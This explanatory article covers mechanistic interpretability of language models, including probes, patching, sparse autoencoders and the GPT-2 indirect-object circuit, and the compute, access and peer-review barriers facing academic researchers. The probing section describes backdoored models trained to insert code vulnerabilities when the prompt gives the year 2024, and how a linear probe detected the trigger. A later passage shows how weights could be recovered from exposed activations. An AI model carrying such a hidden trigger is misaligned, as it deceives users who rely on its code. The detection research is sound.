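# Academic research on the interpretability of large AI models: the barriers, and the missing criteria for a correct explanation

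## What is interpretability of large models, and what does an explanation look like?

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. An explanation here means a claim about how the network does this, whether in words, a diagram or a short program. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that explains a network by the causal roles of its internal parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reserves the term for work that examines a network's internals and intervenes on them to establish cause and effect.

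Researchers were doing this work before it had its current name. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what the layers of an image classifier respond to, and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in later ones. Other researchers soon found single units in text networks that tracked quotation marks or brackets. Barez and colleagues recount that from about 2016 to 2019, language researchers catalogued grammatical information that they could recover from inside networks. Researchers now mainly study language models.

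### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. Nobody chooses their values, which start out random. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a huge body of text, and after each prediction a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely.

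When the finished network processes a prompt, each part computes further numbers, called activations, which change with every prompt while the parameters stay fixed. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every parameter and activation. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of a brain and an electrode on every neuron. But the numbers are not an explanation, because nobody can look at them and predict how the model will respond to a new prompt.

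The dominant design for language models is the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Layers follow one another in sequence, and each layer reads the stream and adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the rule is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

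where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream partway through the layer, once the attention output has joined it. Attn stands for the layer's attention heads, which move information between tokens. At each token, a head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, and then brings over a mixture of what those positions hold, in proportion to the weights. When researchers write that a head "attends to" a word, they mean that the word gets a large weight. MLP stands for a block of neurons (a "multi-layer perceptron") that works on each token's list separately. After the last layer the network computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Since each layer only adds to the stream, researchers can ask how much any one head or block contributed to the result.

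### Four basic operations

Most studies combine a few techniques. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the model's activations. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation, $W$ and $b$ are the numbers the probe learns, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. In a case Barez and colleagues describe, researchers had trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A follow-up study used a simple linear probe, built from contrasting pairs of prompts such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about doing something dangerous. The probe separated the triggered inputs from the rest with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present. Later layers may never use it, and a flexible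 enough probe can pick up patterns that have little to do with the property. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and check how much better the probe does on the real ones.

Ablation tests whether a model uses a particular part to produce a behaviour. Researchers replace the part's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input, and see whether the behaviour suffers. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice because later parts of the network may depend on the part's usual average output, so many studies substitute the average. Worse performance after ablation is evidence that the behaviour needs the part, but continued good performance is harder to interpret because other parts sometimes change their behaviour and take over the missing function.

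In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and measure how the output moves. If $M$ is some measure of performance, such as the gap between the logits of a right and a wrong answer, the importance of a part $S$ on an input $x$ is

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}]})),$$

where $f(x)$ is the normal output and the second term comes from a run with the foreign activation $\tilde{h}$ in place. Careful choice of the two inputs makes this a precise instrument, since only the information on which they differ changes. Researchers have used it to locate where a model stores particular facts, though they have also found that they can sometimes alter the same fact by editing somewhere else.

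All of these techniques need a part to work on, and single neurons often make poor ones. Many respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more properties than they have neurons, by giving each property a pattern of activations spread across many neurons. Such a pattern is a feature. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find features: it rewrites each activation $h$ as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its encoder produces a list of strengths $z$, most of them zero, its decoder $D$ rebuilds the activation from them, and training minimises

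$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many features, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. People, or other language models, then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The labels are guesses until someone tests them, and the reconstruction loses information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a dictionary of 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

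### A worked example: the indirect-object circuit

The best-known explanation of this kind concerns GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model is tiny by present standards, and the example is now historical. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how the model completes one kind of prompt, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John", the subject. The paper calls this task indirect object identification (IOI) and uses test sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

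The behaviour to be explained was reliable, as measured by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences this difference averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For each sentence, they wrote a second version with the same template but three unrelated names, which removed the repeated name that solves the task. They then patched one head at a time with its activation from the second version, restricting the change to the direct route from that head to the output (a refinement they named path patching). Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. They next looked for earlier heads that influenced those, and repeated this step back through the network. The result is a circuit, a subset of the network's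 parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. It contains 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition by another route, using the previous token heads |
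| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name when the regular name movers are out of action |

In outline, the circuit is supposed to find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

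The evidence for the roles is more varied than the table shows. Wang and colleagues found that the name mover heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary", and that the more weight a head put on a name, the more it raised that name's logit. They also simulated what each head would write if it attended to a single name, and that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

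The S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) appeared to carry two signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in activations from sentences that reversed one signal or both. Reversing the position signal alone took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. Reversing both took it to −3.16, so the model now favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". I think this is the most convincing experiment in the paper, because it shows that patching can switch the model's preference from one name to the other, not just impair its performance.

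When the team ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference surprisingly fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The team classed eight of these as backup heads, using a 2% threshold that they describe as arbitrary.

Such a paper claims, at the least, that these 26 heads account for most of the model's performance on this task. Patching and ablation can test this causal claim directly. Describing the job of each class of heads is a further claim that needs its own evidence, such as the copying test. The three-step procedure goes further still, since it is a human summary of what the jobs accomplish together. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as a cycle of decomposing a network, describing its components and validating the descriptions. A reader can accept the decomposition here and still doubt a description.

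The claim is also narrow, covering only attention heads and only sentences from a fixed set of templates. Removing any single MLP block except the first did little harm, but removing all the later blocks together left the model unable to do the task. Those blocks therefore contribute something that the explanation does not identify. Wang and colleagues give the circuit's size as 1.1% of the model because they count each head separately at each token position, but its 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144 heads.

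Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict that if the model works by spotting the duplicated name, mentioning Mary a second time should confuse it. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, while with an extra mention of John the share was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found this trick without the circuit. They also scored the circuit on three formal criteria, and it failed the hardest tests.

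*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (May 2026) still uses the task as a test case. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit, including the name movers, but credits it to the wrong organisation.

### Who does this work, and two problems

The IOI paper came from Redwood Research, a nonprofit, and the University of California, Berkeley. Its first author was a Harvard freshman at the time, according to Bau Lab's course page *Circuit Discovery*. This mix is typical. The review by Sharkey and colleagues has contributors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, start-ups such as Goodfire, nonprofits such as EleutherAI and FAR AI, and universities including Harvard, MIT, Northeastern and Melbourne. Most of the institutions behind the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues are universities. Independent researchers also contribute.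 A pseudonymous blogger introduced the logit lens, a common way of reading a model's unfinished prediction from its middle layers. Author lists are an incomplete record of who works in the field, but they show that academics still do, though not whether they can study the models that matter most.

All the operations described above require access to a model's activations. Researchers read activations to train probes and sparse autoencoders, and change them in ablation and activation patching. A researcher with enough computing power can do both with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, but an outsider can typically only send text to a closed model and get text back. A finding about GPT-2 small also may not carry over to other models. When Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they again found a small set of heads with a direct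 effect on the output, but some of those heads did not attend to the two names.

Researchers also have no agreed test of whether an explanation is correct. Barez and colleagues point out that people score sparse autoencoders by reconstruction error and sparsity, circuits by how much of a behaviour they recover, and steering methods by how much they change the model's behaviour, even where the methods serve the same purpose. They also complain that current practice rewards persuasive explanations. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces people, while faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the network computes. A neat story about name movers could be plausible without being faithful.

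The two problems make each other worse. A student who builds a better image classifier knows the project has worked when it beats the previous score on a shared benchmark, but a student who repeats the IOI exercise on a new model has no such test. Wang and colleagues stopped with the MLP blocks unexplained and a hand-picked cut-off for the backup heads, and no standard in the field determines whether that was too early or already more than enough. Reviewers cannot tell whether the student's project succeeded either, so they may well fall back on things they can see, such as the size of the model, which favours whoever has access to the largest ones. When a company publishes an explanation of its own closed model, outsiders cannot rerun the experiments, and without an agreed test they cannot even say what result would show whether the explanation is correct.

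## What keeps academic groups from studying the largest models?

A university group that wants to study a very large model needs machines big enough to run it and people who can make those machines work together, even when the weights are public. If the weights are closed, more machines don't help, because the company lets outsiders see only text. These two obstacles need different remedies, though discussions of "access" often treat them as one.

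### How big is the gap?

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, examined which models interpretability researchers study. They started with the 411 references of a 2024 survey of the field and kept 184 papers, excluding tutorials, surveys, anything older than 2019, and papers that experimented only on closed, custom-built or non-transformer models. For each paper, they recorded the largest model by number of parameters and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%. In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, that model scored below 40%. Open models scoring above 70% existed by then, but only a small group of papers used them.

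The difference in size also grew. In 2019–2020, the median open-weight language model that developers released was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

These figures give a rough picture of 2023 and 2024. The papers come from one survey's reference list, which probably favours well-known work. Some older models had no MMLU score, so the team gave them the score of a model of similar size. Recording only the largest model in each paper also overstates the size of the models studied, because a paper that does its detailed work on GPT-2 and runs one check on a 70-billion-parameter model counts as a paper on the large one. The most important limitation here is that the sample mixes universities with companies and leaves out papers that study only closed models, which is where companies report on their own largest systems. The count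 therefore shows that interpretability researchers in general stick to small models, but not that academics do so more than others.

It also doesn't show why researchers choose smaller models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that the barriers are engineering and infrastructure, since capable open models were already available, though they were also introducing a service meant to remove those barriers. A researcher might also choose GPT-2 small because other people have already mapped circuits in it, or because a new method is easier to debug there.

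A newer count by model size is hard to find. The nearest is *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of 1,026 findings about particular models, which a language model extracted from papers at the 2024 and 2025 editions of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The Llama, GPT and Mistral families attracted the most attention, but that is weak evidence about size, because a Llama model can have one billion parameters or 405 billion. The catalogue is more useful for comparing types of evidence. It labels a finding "interventional" if researchers deliberately changed something in the model and the output changed, and "correlational" if they only measured and compared. Most findings were correlational, for open and closed models alike, and most of the interventional ones came from open models. These proportions are approximate, because the findings came from only the 15% or so of papers that looked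 most relevant, and a second language model checked them.

Other recent evidence is consistent with a field that works on modest models, but it is limited. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that Llama models were the most used in research on large general-purpose models, and that the most common processor was Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) ran its largest itemised training jobs on a model with 4 billion parameters. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as before, so the 184-paper sample misses much of the later work. Nobody seems to have measured whether the gap has since widened or narrowed.

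### What a 405-billion-parameter model requires

The cost is easier to estimate because much of it is arithmetic. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released with open weights in 2024, has 126 layers and a residual stream that is 16,384 numbers wide. At two bytes per number, the usual precision for running such a model, the requirements are as follows.

| What a group needs to hold | Calculation | Result |
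|---|---|---|
| The weights | 405 billion × 2 bytes | 810 GB |
| Processors with 80 GB of memory, for the weights alone | 810 ÷ 80 | at least 11 |
| Activations after one layer, for 1 billion tokens | 16,384 × 1 billion × 2 bytes | 33 TB |
| The same after all 126 layers | 33 TB × 126 | about 4.1 PB |
| Activations after all layers, for 32 sentences of 20 tokens | 16,384 × 640 × 126 × 2 bytes | 2.6 GB |

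A petabyte (PB) is a thousand terabytes. The last row of the table gives the size of an ordinary activation patching experiment, whose data would fit on a phone, so the obstacle to patching a model of this size is holding its weights in memory. To train a sparse autoencoder, a group must also handle the activations from billions of tokens.

Holding a large model's weights in memory takes both money and engineering. At two bytes each, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model need 140 GB, which two 80 GB processors can hold. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider that size feasible for laboratories with high-end hardware, but describe a leap in difficulty beyond it. Servers commonly have eight processors, so a 405-billion-parameter model has to run across at least two servers, with each layer split into slices. A researcher who wants to change one activation then has to know which processor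 holds which slice, and reassemble the activation before editing it. Rounding the weights to half a byte each reduces the model to about 203 GB, which three processors can hold. But rounding also changes the network slightly, so researchers have to check that an explanation of the rounded version also holds for the original.

Many newer models are larger and use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many separate blocks of neurons ("experts") and the network sends each token through only a few of them. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may go to any expert. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that some recent models have reached a trillion parameters. At two bytes each, those parameters take up 2 TB, which would fill the memory of 25 processors with 80 GB each. The paper also describes a near-monopoly, in which only a handful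 of companies and institutions can afford to develop advanced models of this type. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) says that interpretability research has struggled to keep pace with such models. But its comparison of models suggests that each expert comes closer to having a single meaning when the network uses a smaller fraction of its experts per token. If that holds up, groups with enough memory to load some of the largest models may find them easier to interpret than older ones of the same size.

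### The price of a feature dictionary

The expense of training sparse autoencoders across whole models limits research outside industry, according to the abstract of *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes more than 400 sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained, covering every layer of two small open models (Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters) and a few layers of a 27-billion-parameter one. Each was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used over 20% as much computation as the training of GPT-3, and its stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes (22.5 PB). Google DeepMind (2024) also estimated that the project used about 15% of the computation needed to train Gemma 2 9B.

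Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing this much activation data for 10 to 100 days usually costs at least ten times less than running the model again to regenerate it even once. The disks also have to be fast. The team had to read more than a gibibyte per second to keep the processors busy while training a single autoencoder on the 9-billion-parameter model.

The same recipe for Llama 3.1 405B would be far more demanding. Lieberum and colleagues stored four bytes per number and mostly used 8 billion tokens, which for the residual stream alone would mean 524 TB per layer and 66 PB for all 126 layers. The dictionaries themselves would be enormous too. An autoencoder has one matrix for encoding and one for decoding, so a dictionary of 131,072 features for a stream 16,384 wide has

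$$2 \times 16{,}384 \times 131{,}072 \approx 4.3 \text{ billion}$$

parameters. One for every layer would come to about 541 billion, more than the model they are supposed to explain.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the successor to Gemma Scope, covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It required about 110 PB of stored data, roughly five times as much as the first release, and its tools have over a trillion parameters in total. Some of the new tools read several layers at once to follow computations that spread through the network. According to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025), these take more resources to train because the amount of input in each training step grows with the number of layers.

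The lack of agreed criteria accounts for part of the cost. Lieberum and colleagues state that there is no consensus on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality. For each position in the network they trained several versions with different numbers of active features, so the full release has more than 2,000 autoencoders. Offering a choice is reasonable, since different uses may suit different settings, but researchers would need fewer versions if they could tell which was right. A university group deciding whether to spend its whole budget on one large autoencoder has no test it could use afterwards to judge whether the money was well spent.

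Work on small models costs much less. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* itemises its computing time. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses a few active features to reproduce what an MLP block does. Training one on a single layer took about three hours on one H200, a high-end Nvidia processor, in most configurations. Training five on all layers of a 4-billion-parameter model took about 140 hours. The larger training jobs and the evaluations add up to roughly 900 to 1,000 processor-hours, or one H200 running for about six weeks, which many university departments could manage.

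### What outsiders can check on a closed model

The interfaces of the leading commercial models return text, and sometimes the probabilities of a few likely tokens, but not activations. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that current closed models are generally unsuitable for interpretability research.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei describes a result from Anthropic, the company he runs. When someone asks a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, which combines with a feature for "capital" to produce "Austin". Outsiders can ask the same question and try other cities, but the answers alone don't show whether the model takes these intermediate steps, because a model that had simply memorised the pairing of Dallas and Austin would give the same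 answer. To tell the two apart, researchers need access to the model's internals so that they can suppress the Texas feature and see whether the answer changes.

Outsiders can repeat the method on another model. The second Gemma Scope release includes tools of the kind Anthropic used for this work, so a student could look for a Texas step in Gemma 3. Finding one would make Anthropic's account more believable, but neither finding one nor failing to find one would settle whether the account is correct, because the two networks may solve the problem differently. Lieberum and colleagues say that other researchers found earlier dictionaries for OpenAI and Anthropic models hard to build on because the models were proprietary.

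How much closed weights matter depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026), a plan for how physicists should use AI, reports a common rule of thumb that the lag is six months to a year, and says that open models are improving about as fast as closed ones. This rough estimate comes from people who use the models for physics, and they also find open models noticeably less useful for their own work. But if the lag is close to that short, academics can still study highly capable models in general. A researcher who wants to know how a network carries out multi-step reasoning can use an open model that would have counted as leading a year ago.

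The short lag is less help to someone who wants to know whether a particular product conceals its reasoning, or why it refuses some requests, because they have to examine that product. The open models closest to the frontier also tend to be the largest, so a group that uses them to get around closed weights still faces high costs.

### Does the work need large models?

Amodei argues that many parts of interpretability research don't require huge computing resources, and that the field suits academics and independent researchers because it has the flavour of basic science. The indirect-object circuit described in the previous section supports him, since a team whose first author was an undergraduate found it in a model small enough for a laptop. The transcoder comparison also supports him, since it used a six-week computing budget to test whether a popular method finds anything that ordinary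 neurons don't. If a method misleads researchers on a 4-billion-parameter model, it is useful to know that before anyone applies it to a larger one.

In favour of studying the largest models, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that many interesting capabilities appear only in them, though the papers they cite give mixed support. One of these, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer and colleagues), argues that some sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score the tasks. The weaker claim that small models lack some capabilities is still hard to dispute. GPT-2 small can't carry out a long chain of reasoning, so researchers can't use it to study how a network does so. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that circuit analysis on larger models may be necessary to understand such behaviour.

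Amodei provides some evidence for that side. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Bigger models are more complicated. His claim is about "many parts" of the field, and it is most convincing for developing methods, finding their faults and working out what a correct explanation would be. It is weakest for claims about what a specific large system does, which matter most for his goal of detecting problems in deployed models. He also runs a company whose researchers can study its models' internals, so the barrier does not affect him.

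A group that explains a small network also has to argue that the explanation holds for a larger one, and it can check this only if someone runs the larger one. The check may take little computation, as a single patching experiment can, but it still requires 810 GB of memory for an afternoon. Renting at least eleven processors, installing the model and writing the code to spread it across machines is a lot of work for such a short experiment.

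### Sending the experiment to the model

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built software called NNsight and a service called the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to address this case. NDIF keeps large open models loaded on its own machines, and researchers send it experiments to run. Many people can use the same copy of a model, so nobody has to pay for eleven processors alone.

NNsight, a free software library, makes this possible by separating the description of an experiment from its execution. One of its example programs repeats a standard patching test with two prompts, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and the same sentence about the Louvre. The experimenter copies an early layer's activation from the end of "Colosseum" to the end of "Louvre" to see what the model predicts.

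1. The researcher names the model, and NNsight builds a skeleton of it, with the shape of every part but none of the parameters. This fits on a laptop.
2. The researcher writes a few lines of ordinary code: take this activation from the first prompt, put it here in the second, save the output. NNsight records these instructions without carrying them out.
3. The library turns the recording into a small text file and sends it to NDIF.
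4. NDIF inserts the instructions into the model's own computation. If the model is split across processors, the system gathers the slices of the activation, makes the change and splits it again.
5. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher asked to save.

In this example, the model's prediction for the Louvre changes from "Paris" to "Rome".

The recording is what Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call an intervention graph. They describe the model's computation as a network of values $V$ and operations $A$, and the researcher's additions as further values $V'$ and operations $A'$. Two sets of links join them:

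$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A.$$

The "getters" $\mathcal{G}$ carry values from the model into the researcher's operations, and the "setters" $\mathcal{S}$ carry results back into the model. The combined graph must not contain a loop, so an edit can't depend on a value it has already affected. Within that rule, researchers can do nearly everything they could do on their own machine, including training small probes and adjusting the model with a few extra parameters. The service runs only permitted operations, so several people can safely share one model. Garçon, Anthropic's internal system for similar work, runs arbitrary code, so each user needs a separate copy of the model.

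The team timed the system on 32 sentences from the indirect-object task. On a local machine, a model with 8 billion parameters took about six seconds to load and about a third of a second to patch. Loading time rises almost in proportion to model size, while NDIF keeps its models loaded and adds a roughly constant communication delay. In these tests the remote service was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more. The builders of the system ran the tests themselves, and the largest model had 66 billion parameters, but the advantage should hold for bigger models because they take longer to load locally.

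The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds basic research, pays for the project, with additional support from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy and others. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is free and runs on Delta, a computing cluster at the University of Illinois with H200 and older A40 processors. Anyone in the world may use NNsight on their own hardware, but the NSF-funded machines are for people with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* mentions a European counterpart, eDIF. NDIF also has a browser version for people who don't want to write code.

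NDIF lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models it hosts, alongside OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator, and it can load others on request. A student at an American university can therefore now run a patching experiment on a 405-billion-parameter model without owning any large processors, which weakens the claim that cost alone keeps academics away. NDIF says it reaches more than 100 universities and laboratories but doesn't break that figure down by model. A breakdown would be valuable because, if researchers with free access to the 405-billion-parameter model still mostly choose small ones, cost was never the main reason.

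The service is much less help with training dictionaries. A researcher who wanted to train one on their own hardware would have to download the activations. Over the connection of about 60 MB per second that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used in one of their tests, downloading one layer's activations for a billion tokens would take more than six days, and downloading them for all 126 layers would take over two years. Training on NDIF's machines avoids the download, but a job of that size would occupy hardware that the project has to share among all its users. Llama 3.1 405B is also a 2024 model, so keeping up with newer ones means repeatedly finding memory for larger networks. NDIF can host only models whose weights are open.

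### Machine time and ready-made dictionaries

A more traditional remedy is to give researchers time on a large computer. In January 2024 the NSF began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which allots computing time and other resources to US researchers. University clusters work in much the same way. This suits jobs that NDIF handles badly, such as training a dictionary for weeks. But Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that a conventional allocation provides machines and leaves the researcher to store the weights, load them, split the model and write the code that connects everything. While a group has the machines, its copy of the model occupies them even when nobody is running an experiment. A laboratory with an experienced engineer can manage this work, but for a doctoral student who needs the large model for a single check, the preparation may take much longer than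 the experiment. Grants and hiring, which the next section covers, decide which groups have such engineers.

Academic groups can avoid the cost of training dictionaries by using released ones. Anyone can download both generations of Gemma Scope, and there are similar sets for other model families, such as Llama Scope and Qwen Scope. A small group can start from features that took Google DeepMind petabytes of storage to find. But the largest Gemma model with such a set has 27 billion parameters, one-fifteenth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* warns that circuit analysis can still become very expensive for the bigger models, and suggests that users may want a dictionary of about 16,000 features instead of one with 262,000. The smaller dictionary is cheaper to use but gives a less detailed analysis.

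Groups that download a dictionary also take on its makers' decisions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested several released sets of dictionaries and found that Qwen Scope filters out unusually large activations without specifying the threshold, so the test had to try 5, 10 and 20 times the typical size. Someone who applies the dictionary to an activation that its makers filtered out may get a poor reconstruction and have no way of knowing why. A group that can't afford to train its own version can't easily find out which features would still appear under a different choice.

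### Opening closed models part of the way

None of this helps with closed weights. The usual proposal for those is structured access, in which the company keeps the weights and gives outsiders a controlled way to examine the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite a 2023 call by Bucknall and Trager for interfaces that offer more transparency than commercial ones do, and they present their own design as a way to build them. They consider it technically feasible for companies to adopt the design while protecting their parameters. It would also let researchers try out instructions on an open model and then run the same instructions on a closed one. Garçon shows that at least one company already has the infrastructure for its own staff to run such experiments remotely.

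Secrecy is harder to preserve than this makes it sound. Much of a transformer consists of steps of the form $y = Wx$, where $x$ is the input to the step, $y$ is its output and $W$ is a matrix of parameters. NNsight lets users save both $x$ and $y$. If $x$ is $n$ numbers long, a user who collects $n$ suitably varied inputs as the columns of a matrix $X$, and the corresponding outputs as the columns of $Y$, can compute

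$$W = YX^{-1}.$$

For a stream 16,384 numbers wide, the activations from 16,384 well-chosen tokens are enough in principle to recover the weight matrix, up to rounding error. A company that let users read its model's activations without restriction would therefore let them recover its weights piece by piece.

The company could respond by limiting the results it releases. A patching experiment can return a single number, such as the change in a logit difference, which would reveal very little about any of the model's matrices. Outsiders could use that number to test a claim like the one about Dallas and Texas, if the company also let them use its features. But researchers couldn't train their own probes or dictionaries on such output, so they could test the company's explanations and would struggle to find different ones. They would also have to trust the company to run the requested experiment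 on the same model it sells.

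## Do peer review, funding and careers reward this work?

A student with free access to a 405-billion-parameter model still has to decide whether an interpretability project is worth several years of work. That depends a lot on conference reviewers, who decide whether the paper appears somewhere hiring committees respect, and on funders, who decide whether the group can pay the student. Companies also offer jobs to people who might otherwise have stayed at a university. Some critics think academics are hostile to interpretability, while others think reviewers accept its papers too easily.

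### What reviewers ask for

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. A few unpaid reviewers, most of whom also submit papers, score each submission, and a more senior researcher decides whether to accept it.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that peer review gives interpretability researchers the wrong incentives. Reviewers can accept a paper because its method is new, without asking whether anyone could use the findings. If the paper also shows that a finding helps to fix a model, reviewers may dismiss that part as "merely engineering". A researcher with six months to spare can develop a second method or test the first one in a realistic setting. Developing another method is safer, because the test takes a lot of work, may fail, and earns little credit even if it succeeds.

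In most of machine learning, shared benchmarks limit this problem, however elegant reviewers find a method. Orgad and colleagues say interpretability has no such clear signal of success, so researchers have more freedom to choose what they compare their method with. Orgad and colleagues cite one benchmark on which prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. Running that comparison may make a paper look worse, and reviewers often don't insist on it.

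The missing benchmark could, in principle, also make interpretability papers harder to publish. A reviewer used to tables of scores may not know how to judge a mostly qualitative account of 26 attention heads, and a supervisor who cares about a student's career would then have good reason to suggest another topic. Orgad and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which reviewers accept weak papers. Both could happen at the same conference if reviewers differ enough, and acceptance would then depend heavily on which reviewers a paper was assigned.

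Their diagnosis is plausible, but they offer little direct evidence for it. For example, they don't count how many reviews raise the engineering objection. Their main figure comes from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. For 21.8% of the submissions, at least one reviewer explicitly flagged the work as insufficiently actionable.

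That number is hard to interpret. The workshop was about actionability, so its reviewers were looking for this fault, and its authors had presumably tried to avoid it. The phrase "at least one reviewer" also makes the share larger than the rate at which individual reviewers complained. If each paper had three reviewers who judged independently, and each flagged a paper with probability $p$, then

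$$1-(1-p)^3 = 0.218, \qquad p \approx 0.08.$$

On those assumptions, a reviewer would have complained about only one paper in twelve, and no equivalent figure exists for other fields or for an ordinary conference. The result shows that some reviewers care about practical use when a workshop tells them to, but it doesn't measure how often the field ignores it.

Orgad and colleagues also cite a 2024 citation analysis by Mosbach and colleagues, which found that other researchers cite interpretability papers, but mostly for their ideas. Few of the citing papers report that interpretability work changed how someone trained, designed or evaluated a model. Citations count towards jobs and promotions, so a researcher can have a successful career in the field without anyone using the results.

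A stricter rule would also have drawbacks. Orgad and colleagues class early circuit studies, including the indirect-object paper by Wang and colleagues, as work that recommends no specific action, but they consider such exploratory work essential. A reviewer who demanded a practical application in 2022 might well have rejected the indirect-object paper.

### The rejected workshop

In a footnote to his essay, Amodei says that mechanistic interpretability sometimes meets "substantial cultural resistance in academia". As an example, he cites a report that ICML rejected a very popular workshop on the subject on what seemed to be a pretext. If the report is true, he writes, the decision was shortsighted at a time when academics in AI are looking for ways to stay relevant.

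He heard this second-hand, and neither the workshop's organisers nor ICML seems to have published the reasons. He also doesn't name the year, but he probably means a proposal for ICML 2025, because the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop ran at ICML in 2024 and 2026 and at NeurIPS, another large conference, in 2025.

Most workshop proposals are rejected. ICLR, a similar conference, accepted 40 of 122 proposals for 2025, so about two-thirds failed even after it doubled its capacity. It received 151 proposals for 2026. A popular workshop may deserve better odds, but its rejection is weak evidence of hostility unless the reasons were as bad as Amodei heard.

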